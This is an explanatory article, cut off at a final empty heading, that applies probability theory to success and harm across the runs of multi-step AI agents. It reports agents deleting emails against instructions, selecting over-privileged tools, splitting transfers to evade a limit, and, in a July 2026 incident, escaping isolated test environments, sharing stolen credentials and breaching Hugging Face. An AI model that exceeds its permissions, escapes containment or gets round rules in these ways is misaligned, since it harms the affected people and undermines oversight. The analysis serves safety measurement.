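# The joint risk of success and harm over the whole run of a multi-step AI agent

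## What is the joint risk of success and harm, for one action and for a whole run?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program that produces text, carries out a task by operating other software. It may search a mailbox, edit a file or send a payment, one action after another, until it finishes or gives up. By the end, the agent may have achieved what the user wanted without causing harm, caused harm without achieving it, done both, or done neither. The joint risk of success and harm is the set of probabilities of these four outcomes. Separate success and harm rates give less information because they don't show how often both occur in the same task.

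### Steps, runs and states

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and tells it to ask before deleting anything. The model can access the mailbox only through a surrounding program, the harness, which sends it the request and a list of tools such as "list messages", "archive" and "delete". The model replies with a tool call, the harness executes the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next call based on that result.

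A step is one action by the agent and what it observes in return. A run is the whole sequence of steps, from receiving the task to stopping. Many papers call it a trajectory or an episode. The state is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. In the inbox example, the state includes which messages still exist, which folders the agent can reach, and whether the model's input still contains the instruction to ask first.

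Researchers have to simplify the state before they can calculate with it. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) keep three features: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and how far its actions are reversible. These features have five, four and three levels respectively, which gives 60 possible states. Data exposure and tool power never go down in this scheme, so an agent that has read a password counts as exposed to it for the rest of the run.

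### The four outcomes

Let S be the event that the run completes the user's task, and H the event that it causes at least one outcome on a stated list of harms or rule violations. In the inbox example, S occurs if the inbox is tidy at the end, and H occurs if the agent deletes any message without asking. The table below gives invented counts for 100 runs of this task.

| | Harm (H) | No harm (not H) | Total |
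|---|---|---|---|
| Success (S) | 18 (unsafe success) | 62 (safe success) | 80 |
| Failure (not S) | 2 (unsafe failure) | 18 (safe failure) | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The totals give P(S) = 0.80 and P(H) = 0.20. Of the 80 successful runs, 18 caused harm, so P(H given S) is 22.5%. Of the 20 failed runs, 2 caused harm, so P(H given not S) is 10%. In this example, harm is more than twice as common among successful runs as among failed ones. Success and harm therefore have positive dependence, meaning that they occur together more often than the product of their probabilities. P(S and H) is 0.18, while P(S) × P(H) is 0.16.

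*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots, sorts every run into these four cells. It splits the failures because a robot that fails by holding back differs from one that creates physical danger while failing. Not every study reports enough to fill the table. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) scores each run 0 or 1 for success and 0 or 1 for violation. Its safe success rate is the average of success × (1 − violation), and its unsafe success rate is the overall success rate minus that. These figures fill the top row of the table but don't divide the failed runs by whether harm occurred, so P(H given not S) can't be calculated from them. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) scores safety and helpfulness over whole runs on scales from 0 to 3 and reports the average of each. These averages correspond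 to the table's totals and don't give the values of its cells.

### What two separate rates leave open

How much is missing when only the totals are known? Keep P(S) at 80% and P(H) at 20%, and three quite different agents fit:

| Pattern | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | P(H given S) | P(H given not S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only in failed runs | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
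| Success and harm independent | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Harm only in successful runs | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The share of successful runs that also cause harm is zero if harm occurs only in failed runs, and one in four if it occurs only in successful runs. In the second case, a user who is pleased with the result may have no reason to look for the harm.

The totals do set limits. P(S and H) cannot exceed P(S) or P(H), since a run that does both also does each. Nor can the probability of "S or H", which equals P(S) + P(H) − P(S and H), exceed 1. Together these give

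max(0, P(S) + P(H) − 1) ≤ P(S and H) ≤ min(P(S), P(H)).

For the agents in the table, the range is 0 to 20%. The lower limit is above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100%. For example, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs and causes harm in 30% must do both in at least 20%. When harm is rare and success is common, the upper limit is more useful. With P(S) = 0.9 and P(H) = 0.001, the harm rate among successful runs is at most about 0.11%, barely above the overall rate, while among failed runs it could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

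### From one action to the run

A single action may do damage at once, as when the agent deletes the only copy of a contract. It may also change what is likely to happen in the remaining steps. Loading powerful credentials, for example, may harm nobody at that moment and still raise the chance of both S and H later on. An action's joint risk includes both effects. It consists of the four probabilities for the whole run, given the history up to the present step and the action under consideration. These probabilities depend on how the agent will behave afterwards and on which controls are in place, so the same action can have a different joint risk with another agent or in another setting.

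The risk of immediate damage has its own measure. The step hazard is the probability that harm occurs at this step, given the history so far, in a run that has been free of harm until now. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the chain rule that connects the hazards of the steps to the risk of a run. Applied to harm, over N steps, it reads

P(H) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N),

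where λ_t is the hazard at step t, averaged over all the histories that reach that step without harm. With hazards of 1%, 1% and 5% over three steps, the risk of the run is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6.9%. The formula requires no independence between steps. It does require the right hazard at each step, and that hazard depends on what has already happened.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that at first cleans an inbox properly, asking before each deletion. Many harmless exchanges later, the user tells it to resume without repeating the rule, and it begins deleting without approval. Only the history before the command has changed. Something similar happened to Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of her emails against her instructions, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted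 by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue tentatively suggested that the inbox was too large for the agent, as reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A long session can trigger context compaction, in which the agent compresses earlier text to make room for more. If compaction loses the instruction to ask first, the hazard of the next deletion rises sharply.

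Success also depends on the run's history, but in a different way, because it usually needs many steps to go right. If a task has N necessary steps and each goes right independently with probability p, all of them go right with probability pᴺ. Wang and colleagues note that at p = 0.99 this falls below one half at 69 steps. They treat the figure only as a baseline, since an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. In their formal definition, task completion depends only on the final state, while completion within the rules also requires every action along the way to be authorised. An error in the middle of a run can therefore stop affecting S but still count towards H. For example, an agent can fix a badly sorted folder on a second attempt, but it cannot recall a message that has reached the wrong person.

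A run may cause harm through only one bad step, or without any step that looks bad. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent that leaks data by reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it outside the company, each of which is ordinary office work. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulate a bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids splitting a payment to get round the limit. An agent asked to move $2,000 made two transfers of $1,000, which were each within the limit but together broke the rule against splitting.

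Estimating such probabilities requires repeated runs of the same task, because a mixture of tasks can produce patterns that no single task has. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy but sensitive, with P(S) = 0.9 and P(H) = 0.3, and half are hard but less sensitive, with P(S) = 0.5 and P(H) = 0.1. Suppose also that success and harm are independent within each kind. When the tasks are pooled, the harm rate is about 23% among successful runs and 13% among failed ones. This positive dependence comes entirely from the mix. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a related result about the hazard of task failure. Several analysts had concluded from the way success rates fall with task length that this hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that tasks of differing difficulty can produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Repeated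 runs can help distinguish these cases, but only under assumptions such as independence between runs of the same task.

### Violations, attempts and realised harm

The value of P(H) also depends on which events a study counts as harm. A violation is an act that a rule forbids, even if no one is worse off, such as deleting an old newsletter without asking. An attempt is a forbidden action that the agent tries to take, whether or not it goes through. Realised harm is actual loss or injury, and it can occur without a violation, as when the user mistakenly approves the deletion of a contract. For public reporting, OECD's *Name it to tame it* similarly calls actual harm an "AI incident" and potential harm an "AI hazard" (a different meaning from the step hazard above).

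Most of the experiments measure violations. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, checks each change the agent made against a list of authorised changes. If the user wanted one meeting cancelled and the agent also cancelled the whole series, the run counts as a success with an unauthorised side effect. The benchmark measures "authorization noncompliance" and does not estimate how serious the consequences would be. Its results also depend on how it defines success. Some requests are ambiguous, so the agent should respond with a question, and a task with no goal condition automatically counts as achieved. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, or 4.1% when the ambiguous tasks are excluded.

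Researchers disagree about whether to count harmful actions that an agent attempts or proposes but does not carry out. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, count only actions that visibly changed the environment and exclude risky intentions that had no effect. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) also excludes proposed and blocked actions, and treats a run as unsafe after one executed violation. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, include forbidden side effects that the agent only proposes in their formal set-up, but their safety judge scores the calls the agent executed.

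The measured rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts attempted or completed violations. Yu and colleagues ran the same bank scenarios with and without a block on forbidden transfers. In scenarios that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases with the block on and completed a violation in 41% with it off. Because these rates come from separate conditions, their difference is not the share of attempts that the block stopped.

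Counting attempted violations as harm can change the apparent link between success and harm. Sah and colleagues found that agents rarely succeeded after being blocked. The best recovery rate they highlight is 21%, and the rate was near zero in complex retail tasks. Many blocked runs therefore end in failure. If attempts count as harm, these runs are unsafe failures, which raises P(H given not S). If only executed violations count, they are safe failures, and successful runs look more dangerous by comparison.

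### Three claims about whole runs

Defining the events and probabilities makes three common claims about agents precise enough to test. One is that some early actions increase both P(S) and P(H) for the rest of the run, compared with a more cautious action at the same point. This is a stronger claim than that success and harm are positively dependent in a table of results, since a mixture of tasks can produce that dependence by itself.

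Another claim is that a run can be likely to cause harm even though every action in it passes a step check, in which a person or a program approves one proposed action before the harness carries it out. *PASTABench* (2026) argues in general that judging each action in isolation misses how risk accumulates over a run. The data leak and the split payment show that the problem is possible, but not how common it is or whether a check with access to the full history would catch it.

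The definitions alone do not settle the remaining claim, that treating steps as independent understates the risk of a run. Wang and colleagues point out that dependence between steps can make the chance that every step goes right much higher or lower than the independent estimate. Whether the independent estimate of risk is too low or too high depends on which hazard is used in the calculation and how that hazard changes during the run.

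## How can one early action raise both later success and later harm?

An early action can make both success and harm more likely by changing the state from which every later step starts. Suppose an agent is repairing a web service that has stopped responding. It can load production credentials, which give access to the live system that customers use, or continue with its existing limited access. Loading the credentials does no damage in itself, but it lets the agent restart the live servers, which makes a repair more likely. It also makes it possible for a mistaken command to delete customer data.

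*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives a general model of this process. Each step moves the agent from one safety state to another, depending on the current state and the action it chooses. The state includes a running total of safety costs. Because the agent chooses each action based on its current state, a change at one step can affect the run long afterwards.

### The credentials example

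This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect can be. Let C be the event that the agent loads the credentials, with probability 0.4. The repair succeeds with probability 0.9 if C occurs and 0.5 if it doesn't. Each of the ten steps that follow has a hazard of 0.04 with the credentials and 0.002 without them. Success and harm are independent given whether C occurs.

A run avoids harm only if all ten steps do, so

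P(H given C) = 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.335

P(H given not C) = 1 − 0.998¹⁰ = 0.020.

Multiplying along each path gives the joint probabilities. For example, the agent loads the credentials, succeeds and causes harm with probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.335 = 0.121.

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials loaded | 0.239 | 0.121 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.400 |
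| Credentials not loaded | 0.294 | 0.006 | 0.294 | 0.006 | 0.600 |
| All runs | 0.533 | 0.127 | 0.321 | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The overall rates are

P(S) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

P(H) = 0.4 × 0.335 + 0.6 × 0.020 = 0.146

P(S and H) = 0.121 + 0.006 = 0.127.

If success and harm were independent over all runs, P(S and H) would be only 0.66 × 0.146 = 0.096. Harm occurs in a larger share of successful runs, P(H given S) = 0.192, than of failed runs, P(H given not S) = 0.057. (These figures come from the unrounded probabilities.) Harm is therefore more than three times as common among successful runs as among failed ones.

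In this example, success is a sign that the agent probably had the credentials, since 55% of successful runs loaded them and only 12% of failed runs did. Success does not cause harm, because among the runs that loaded the credentials, the harm rate is 33.5% whether or not the repair worked.

### How strong is the dependence?

The gap between 0.127 and 0.096 is the covariance of success and harm, P(S and H) − P(S) × P(H). A positive covariance is the same thing as positive dependence. Write q for P(C), s₁ and s₀ for the probability of success with and without the credentials, and h₁ and h₀ for the probability of harm. Then

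P(S and H) = q s₁h₁ + (1 − q) s₀h₀

P(S) × P(H) = [q s₁ + (1 − q) s₀] × [q h₁ + (1 − q) h₀].

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves s₁h₁ with the coefficient q − q², which is q(1 − q). The coefficient of s₀h₀ is (1 − q) − (1 − q)², which is also q(1 − q). The mixed terms s₁h₀ and s₀h₁ each have the coefficient −q(1 − q). The whole expression therefore factorises:

Cov(S, H) = q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀)(h₁ − h₀).

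With the numbers above, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.315 = 0.030.

Under this formula, an agent can have a low covariance and still be unsafe. An agent that always loads the credentials has q = 1 and a covariance of zero, yet it causes harm in 33.5% of runs. The covariance is also zero if loading the credentials adds risk but doesn't help with the repair, because s₁ then equals s₀.

A positive covariance also doesn't prove that the action caused anything, since a mixture of tasks can produce one too. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to make the agent load the credentials in some runs of a task and withhold them in others. The example assumes that the differences are causal, so in it, making the agent load the credentials raises P(S) from 0.5 to 0.9 and P(H) from 0.020 to 0.335.

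### Does a risky state change the agent's behaviour?

Credentials can raise the hazard even if the agent behaves as before, because the same mistake now does more damage. Risky states may also change how the agent behaves. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a paper from a workshop on multi-turn interactions in language models, hypothesizes that during a long interaction an agent's actions can move the system into risky states, which can make further risky actions more likely. The paper describes both effects with a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and tests them in an experiment inspired by traffic monitoring. The abstract reports that the amplification occurred in practice but gives no effect size. The hypothesis concerns only harm, so it supports a positive h₁ − h₀ but doesn't show that the risky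 state helps the agent succeed.

Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how often agents move between five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", using 2,375 steps in 285 runs. An agent at the safe level had a 54% chance of staying there at the next step and a 32% chance of moving to "mild". From mild, it had a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. If the next move depends only on the current level, the chance of going from safe through mild to a violation in two steps is 0.32 × 0.13, or about 4%. The estimates are averages over many runs, so some of the apparent effect of being at the mild level may come from tasks that were riskier from the start.

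### Wider access and weaker safeguards

Wider access raises the probability of success as well as harm only when the task needs it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 544 scenarios that didn't need it. Each scenario offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The simulator made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. Six of the eleven models chose a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an untried narrow one remained. GPT-5.2 did so 5 times before trying any narrow tool, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two. Each stage included fewer runs than the one before, so the chance of choosing a broad tool rose at least as steeply as these counts.

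An agent in those scenarios takes on extra risk for access that the task does not require. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that showing agents each tool's privilege level raised the share of scenarios completed without a broad tool by up to 32.4 percentage points. Premature use of broad tools fell for every model that had done this at a measurable rate. Irrelevant information in the same format did not have this effect. So at least some of the link between access and success comes from the agent's choice of tool, not from what the task requires.

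Removing a safeguard, like loading credentials, can raise both later success and later harm. A block on risky actions prevents some harm, but it may also stop the agent from finishing. Sah and colleagues found that blocked agents rarely recovered, which suggests that blocking can greatly reduce success. If the harness stops blocking, some safe failures become unsafe successes, while others become safe successes because the block was unnecessary.

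### Pressure, missing rules and opportunity

Pressure to finish could also raise both probabilities, since an agent that keeps trying will complete more tasks and may try more dangerous methods. *Agent Meltdowns* describes agents that encounter an ordinary error, such as a missing file or an inaccessible webpage, and keep looking for another way to finish the task. Some then behave unsafely, even though nobody has attacked or misled them.

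Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, measured the effect of pressure separately from two other conditions. They varied three factors independently:

- Goal pressure: the instructions either did or did not add urgency, such as an approaching release deadline.
- Degraded constraints: the agent saw either its full history or a summary that kept the task but left out the rules on what it was not allowed to do.
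- Unsafe opportunity: the environment either did or did not offer an unauthorised action that the agent could carry out. A permitted way to complete the task was always available.

Five models worked on six kinds of task, including sorting a mailbox and releasing software. Each model ran each task five times under each of the eight combinations, for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action had an observable effect outside the agent. Each row of the table covers 300 runs, combining those with and without pressure.

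| Rules visible to the agent | Unauthorised action available | Runs with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.33% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the design, because an agent cannot take an unauthorised action that the environment doesn't offer. Ying and colleagues present the results as a strong interaction between missing rules and opportunity, but the informative comparison is between 9.33% and 55%, which shows how much the missing rules matter once such an action is available.

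Pressure had a much smaller effect. It raised the loss-of-control rate from 14.5% to 17.7% across all runs, half of which offered no opportunity for a violation. When the rules were missing and the opportunity was present, the rate rose from 49.3% to 60.7%. When the rules were visible, the published totals imply 13 violations in 150 runs without pressure and 15 in 150 with it. With the rules missing, pressure raised the rate by 26.6 points for gpt-5.6-luna and lowered it by 6.7 points for minimax-m2.7, but each rate comes from only 30 runs.

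A test on ten further kinds of task supports the conclusion about missing rules. When agents faced pressure, missing rules and an unsafe opportunity, 62% of 250 runs ended in loss of control. Restoring the rules and changing nothing else reduced this to none of 250. Agents in the original six tasks sometimes broke rules they could see, however, so visible rules don't always prevent harm. In four of the new tasks, the researchers also checked whether summarising was itself the problem. Loss of control occurred in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the rules and in none when it kept them.

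The experiment gives strong evidence about harm but cannot show whether the same conditions raise success. One of its outcome categories combines completed tasks with runs in which the agent correctly reported a block or asked for help. A run that broke the rules counts only as a loss of control, even if the agent completed the task.

Reducing performance pressure may not consistently lower harm. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studied agents that pass work to a subordinate agent. It removed the sentence about performance pressure from the first agent's instructions and retested a GPT model and a DeepSeek model. Harm fell with one model and rose with the other.

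### Longer runs

A longer run gives an agent more chances to complete its task and more chances to cause harm. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that usefulness and risk often grow together, although the number of actions is not a direct measure of risk. In the credentials example, increasing the later steps from ten to twenty raises the probability of harm from 33.5% to 55.8% with credentials and from 2.0% to 3.9% without them. The probability of success also rises if the extra steps let the agent correct a failed repair.

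Some agents seem to depend heavily on those extra steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that rewarding agents for their results over many turns did not consistently improve their individual actions. The advantage of this training was clearer after errors and late in long runs, and according to the paper, it may shrink or reverse when the agent has only a few steps. This dependence is a problem for tasks with irreversible actions, such as financial transfers.

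The hazard at each step can also grow as an agent accumulates information. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents with stored memory on the same inputs after different amounts of earlier history. Violations caused by the memory became more common as the history grew. This increase came mainly from the amount of stored content, and less from the order in which the agents had encountered it. Its size varied considerably between memory designs.

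These findings concern how long an agent is allowed to work or how much history it carries. The number of steps it actually uses is harder to interpret. A run may be long because the agent made good use of its time, or because the task was too hard and it kept failing.

### When harm goes with failure

Incompetence can make success and harm negatively correlated, because an agent that misunderstands a system is likely both to fail and to break something. Suppose the agent misreads the system in 30% of runs. In those runs, it succeeds with probability 0.3 and causes harm with probability 0.2. In the rest, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes harm with probability 0.05. If success and harm are independent within each group, their covariance across all runs is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.3 − 0.8) × (0.2 − 0.05), or about −0.016. Harm then occurs in about 7% of successful runs and 14% of failed ones.

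Harm can also prevent success directly. An agent may delete the database it was supposed to repair, or a monitor may detect the damage and stop the run. Success and harm are then no longer independent within each state, so the covariance has an additional part:

Cov(S, H) = q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀)(h₁ − h₀) + q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀.

Here c₁ is the covariance of success and harm among runs that loaded the credentials, and c₀ is the covariance among runs that did not. If harm spoils the task or ends the run, both are negative and may outweigh the positive part.

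In the original credentials example, 87% of harmful runs succeed, compared with 62% of harmless runs. If causing harm reduced the chance of success by a relative 28% or so in both states, the two rates would be equal. A larger reduction would make the dependence negative.

Suppose instead that any harm stops the run before the repair is complete. No harmful run can then succeed, so the dependence between success and harm is as negative as it can be. Loading the credentials still raises the probability of success from 49% to 60%, because most runs with credentials avoid harm, and it raises the probability of harm from 2% to 33.5%. An early action can therefore make both outcomes more likely even when they never occur in the same run.

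### The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 involved several of these mechanisms. OpenAI was running agents in environments meant to be isolated from the internet to test how well they could find and exploit software flaws. Some agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

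In the Hugging Face incident, access that agents gained early made the later harm possible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first gained internet access, then found exposed credentials and shared them on an improvised message board. Other agents could use what was posted there, so a discovery in one run also raised the risk of harm in others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

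Weaker safeguards and longer runs also contributed. OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, the instructions and harness used in its products reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board.

The effect on success differed from that in the credentials example. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Task difficulty therefore contributed to both failure and harm. METR reports that some agents also crashed their own runs by trying risky experiments for the benefit of the group. OpenAI detected the wider activity on July 19 and began stopping the runs that were still active.

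The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answer through a shortcut but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got it. An agent that submitted the answer and joined the attack would count as an unsafe success if success means passing the automated grader, but if success requires exploiting the intended software flaw, any harmful run on an impossible task is an unsafe failure.

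## Do independent per-step estimates understate the harm risk of a run?

Independent per-step estimates can badly understate the harm risk of a run, usually because the per-step numbers are too low rather than because the steps are treated as independent. A run can move into a more dangerous state than the one it began in, and an estimate based on the starting state doesn't account for this. If the per-step numbers are correct averages over all runs, treating steps as independent usually overstates the chance of at least one harm, because harmful steps tend to occur in the same runs. It also understates the chance of repeated harm.

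### Three ways to combine the risks of steps

The chain rule gives the exact risk of a run of N steps:

P(H) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N).

Here λ_t is the step hazard, which counts only runs that have been free of harm until step t.

The independent formula has the same shape but uses a different number. Let p_t be the share of all runs in which step t causes harm, including runs that have already caused some. If the steps are independent, earlier events make no difference, so λ_t equals p_t and

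P(H) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

The union bound simply adds the probabilities:

P(H) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.

This sum is the average number of harmful steps per run. A run with three harmful steps adds three to the total but counts only once towards P(H), so the sum cannot be smaller than P(H). This holds however the steps depend on each other, and the two are equal when no run causes harm more than once.

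In the credentials example, each step has a hazard of 4% in the 40% of runs that load the credentials and 0.2% in the rest. If runs continue after causing harm, the average hazard of a step is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.002, or 1.72%. The table compares the estimates for runs of ten and fifty steps.

| Calculation | Hazard used for each step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-state estimate | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
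| Exact risk | The hazard among runs still free of harm | 14.6% | 40.5% |
| Average-hazard estimate | 1.72% | 15.9% | 58.0% |
| Union bound | 1.72%, added up | 17.2% | 86.0% |

The start-state estimate and the average-hazard estimate both treat steps as independent. At ten steps, the start-state estimate is about a seventh of the true risk because it leaves out the 40% of runs in which the agent loads the credentials, while the average-hazard estimate is slightly above the true risk.

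### Why the average-hazard estimate is too high

The average-hazard estimate uses 1.72% at every step, but the exact hazard falls as the run goes on. At the first step, 40% of runs have the credentials. Those runs cause harm sooner, so by the tenth step they make up only 32% of the runs still free of harm, and the hazard has fallen to 1.42%. The hazard falls because the mix of remaining runs changes, not because any individual run becomes safer.

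Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, gives the direction of the error. Let p now be the hazard of a particular run, which is 4% with the credentials and 0.2% without them. The run avoids harm over N steps with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average hazard:

E[(1 − p)ᴺ] ≥ (1 − E[p])ᴺ.

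The left side is the true probability of a harmless run, and the right side is the average-hazard estimate of it. For two steps, the left side is larger by the variance of p. An analyst who doesn't know which runs have the credentials therefore overstates the chance of at least one harm by averaging the hazard across runs before multiplying across steps.

The same effect appears in research on task length. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* describes a model in which an agent's hazard of failure stays constant, as in radioactive decay. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard in favour of a declining one. Given Zhao's result, however, the decline may come from mixing easy and hard tasks.

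### How far wrong can independence be?

Dependence between steps can make the true risk of a run much lower than the average-hazard estimate of 15.9%, but not much higher. If the same 1.72% of runs caused harm at every step and all other runs caused none, the risk would be only 1.72%. If no run caused harm more than once, the risk would be 17.2%, the upper limit.

A similar limit holds for any number of steps. Write U for the sum in the union bound. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the average-hazard estimate is at least 1 − e^(−U). That bound is at least 0.63 × U when U is 1 or less, and at least 0.63 when U is larger. The true risk is at most U and at most 1, so the estimate is at least 63% of the true risk. If an independent estimate is too low by a factor of seven, its per-step numbers must be wrong.

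*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin example to show that assuming independence can overstate or understate the risk of error. Two steps each go wrong half the time, so if they were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 75%. If a single coin flip decides both steps, the true chance is 50% when they go wrong on the same side and 100% when they go wrong on opposite sides.

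Harmful steps can exclude one another in practice. An agent can delete the only copy of a database just once, and a user who notices damage may withdraw the agent's access before it does more. The true risk can then exceed the average-hazard estimate, but only up to the limit above.

### The general result

Jensen's inequality covers a run whose hazard stays the same throughout. A more general result from reliability engineering, the study of how the failures of parts combine into the failure of a machine, allows the hazard to vary from step to step. Esary, Proschan and Walkup proved it in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), a report for Boeing's research laboratories. The journal version, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), derives earlier results by Kimball (1951) and Robbins (1954) from the same idea.

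Let Xᵢ be 1 if step i causes harm and 0 otherwise. The variables are associated if every pair of non-decreasing functions of them has a covariance of at least zero. A non-decreasing function is one that never falls when more steps become harmful, such as the number of harmful steps. For associated variables of this kind, Esary and colleagues show that

P(all Xᵢ = 1) ≥ P(X₁ = 1) × … × P(X_N = 1)

P(all Xᵢ = 0) ≥ P(X₁ = 0) × … × P(X_N = 0).

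The proof separates one variable at a time from the product. X₁ and X₂X₃…X_N are both non-decreasing functions of the associated variables X₁, …, X_N, so their covariance is at least zero. The average of X₁X₂…X_N is therefore at least the average of X₁ times the average of X₂X₃…X_N. Repeating the argument on the remaining product gives the first inequality. The variables 1 − Xᵢ are also associated, so the same argument gives the second.

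The second inequality means that assuming independence understates the chance of a harmless run, and so overstates the chance of at least one harm. The first means that the same assumption also understates the chance that every step causes harm.

Harmful steps are associated whenever they share a hidden state that raises the hazard at some steps and lowers it at none. In the credentials example, each step's outcome depends on whether the agent has the credentials and on chance events at that step. These influences are independent, and independent variables are associated. Each Xᵢ is a non-decreasing function of these influences, and non-decreasing functions of associated variables are also associated.

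Independent per-step estimates can understate the harm risk of a run even when every pair of steps has a correlation of zero or more. Suppose that steps 1 and 2 each cause harm with probability one half, independently, and that step 3 causes harm exactly when both or neither of them do. Every pair of steps is then independent, but at least one of the three always causes harm. If all three steps were independent, the probability of harm would be 87.5%.

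### A published claim to the contrary

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that positively correlated errors make a run with no failed steps less likely than it would be under independence. They infer this from the correct observation that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps.

This conclusion is wrong when per-step failure rates are fixed. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of failing, and the steps in a run either all fail or all succeed. Every step then succeeds in 99% of runs, compared with 37% if failures were independent. Khanal and colleagues' inequality would put the figure at no more than about e^(−50), which is practically zero. The variance is higher because failures are concentrated in a few runs, which leaves more runs with none.

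Their experiments may still describe a real pattern. Across ten models, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. Khanal and colleagues report that for most models, success fell faster than independence predicts. Longer tasks may have harder steps, or the hazard may rise during a run. Either would make success fall faster without contradicting the result of Esary and colleagues, which compares runs with the same average failure rate at each step.

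### What experiments on errors found

Two experiments compared independent predictions with actual runs. Both measured errors, not harm, but the arithmetic is the same.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. It also measured how often each model solved each subtask on its own. Multiplying these rates predicted success in 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains, but the models succeeded in 74.4%. These figures exclude two groups of tasks containing chains that no model solved. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual success rates were almost the same.

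Part of this gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the final answer is correct and the earlier steps it depends on are in order, so a run can pass despite some earlier errors. Wan and colleagues also suggest that models that handle the early subtasks in an environment tend to handle the later ones, which would be positive dependence. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

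Lin and colleagues avoided this grading problem by labelling every step. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 512 times on 134 household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from the goal. If errors were independent across steps, 51% of runs would have contained an error after 20 steps and 86% after 50. The observed figures were 38% and 73%.

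Repeated runs of the same task made it possible to separate dependence within a task from differences in difficulty between tasks. The correlation between a correct step and an error-free history was 0.079 over all tasks but only 0.035 within tasks (95% interval 0.002 to 0.067). For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation within tasks was 0.021 and the interval included zero. Under a stricter label that required progress towards the goal, the correlations were 0.395 and 0.265. So the strength of the dependence varies greatly with the definition of an error.

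### When the estimate is too low

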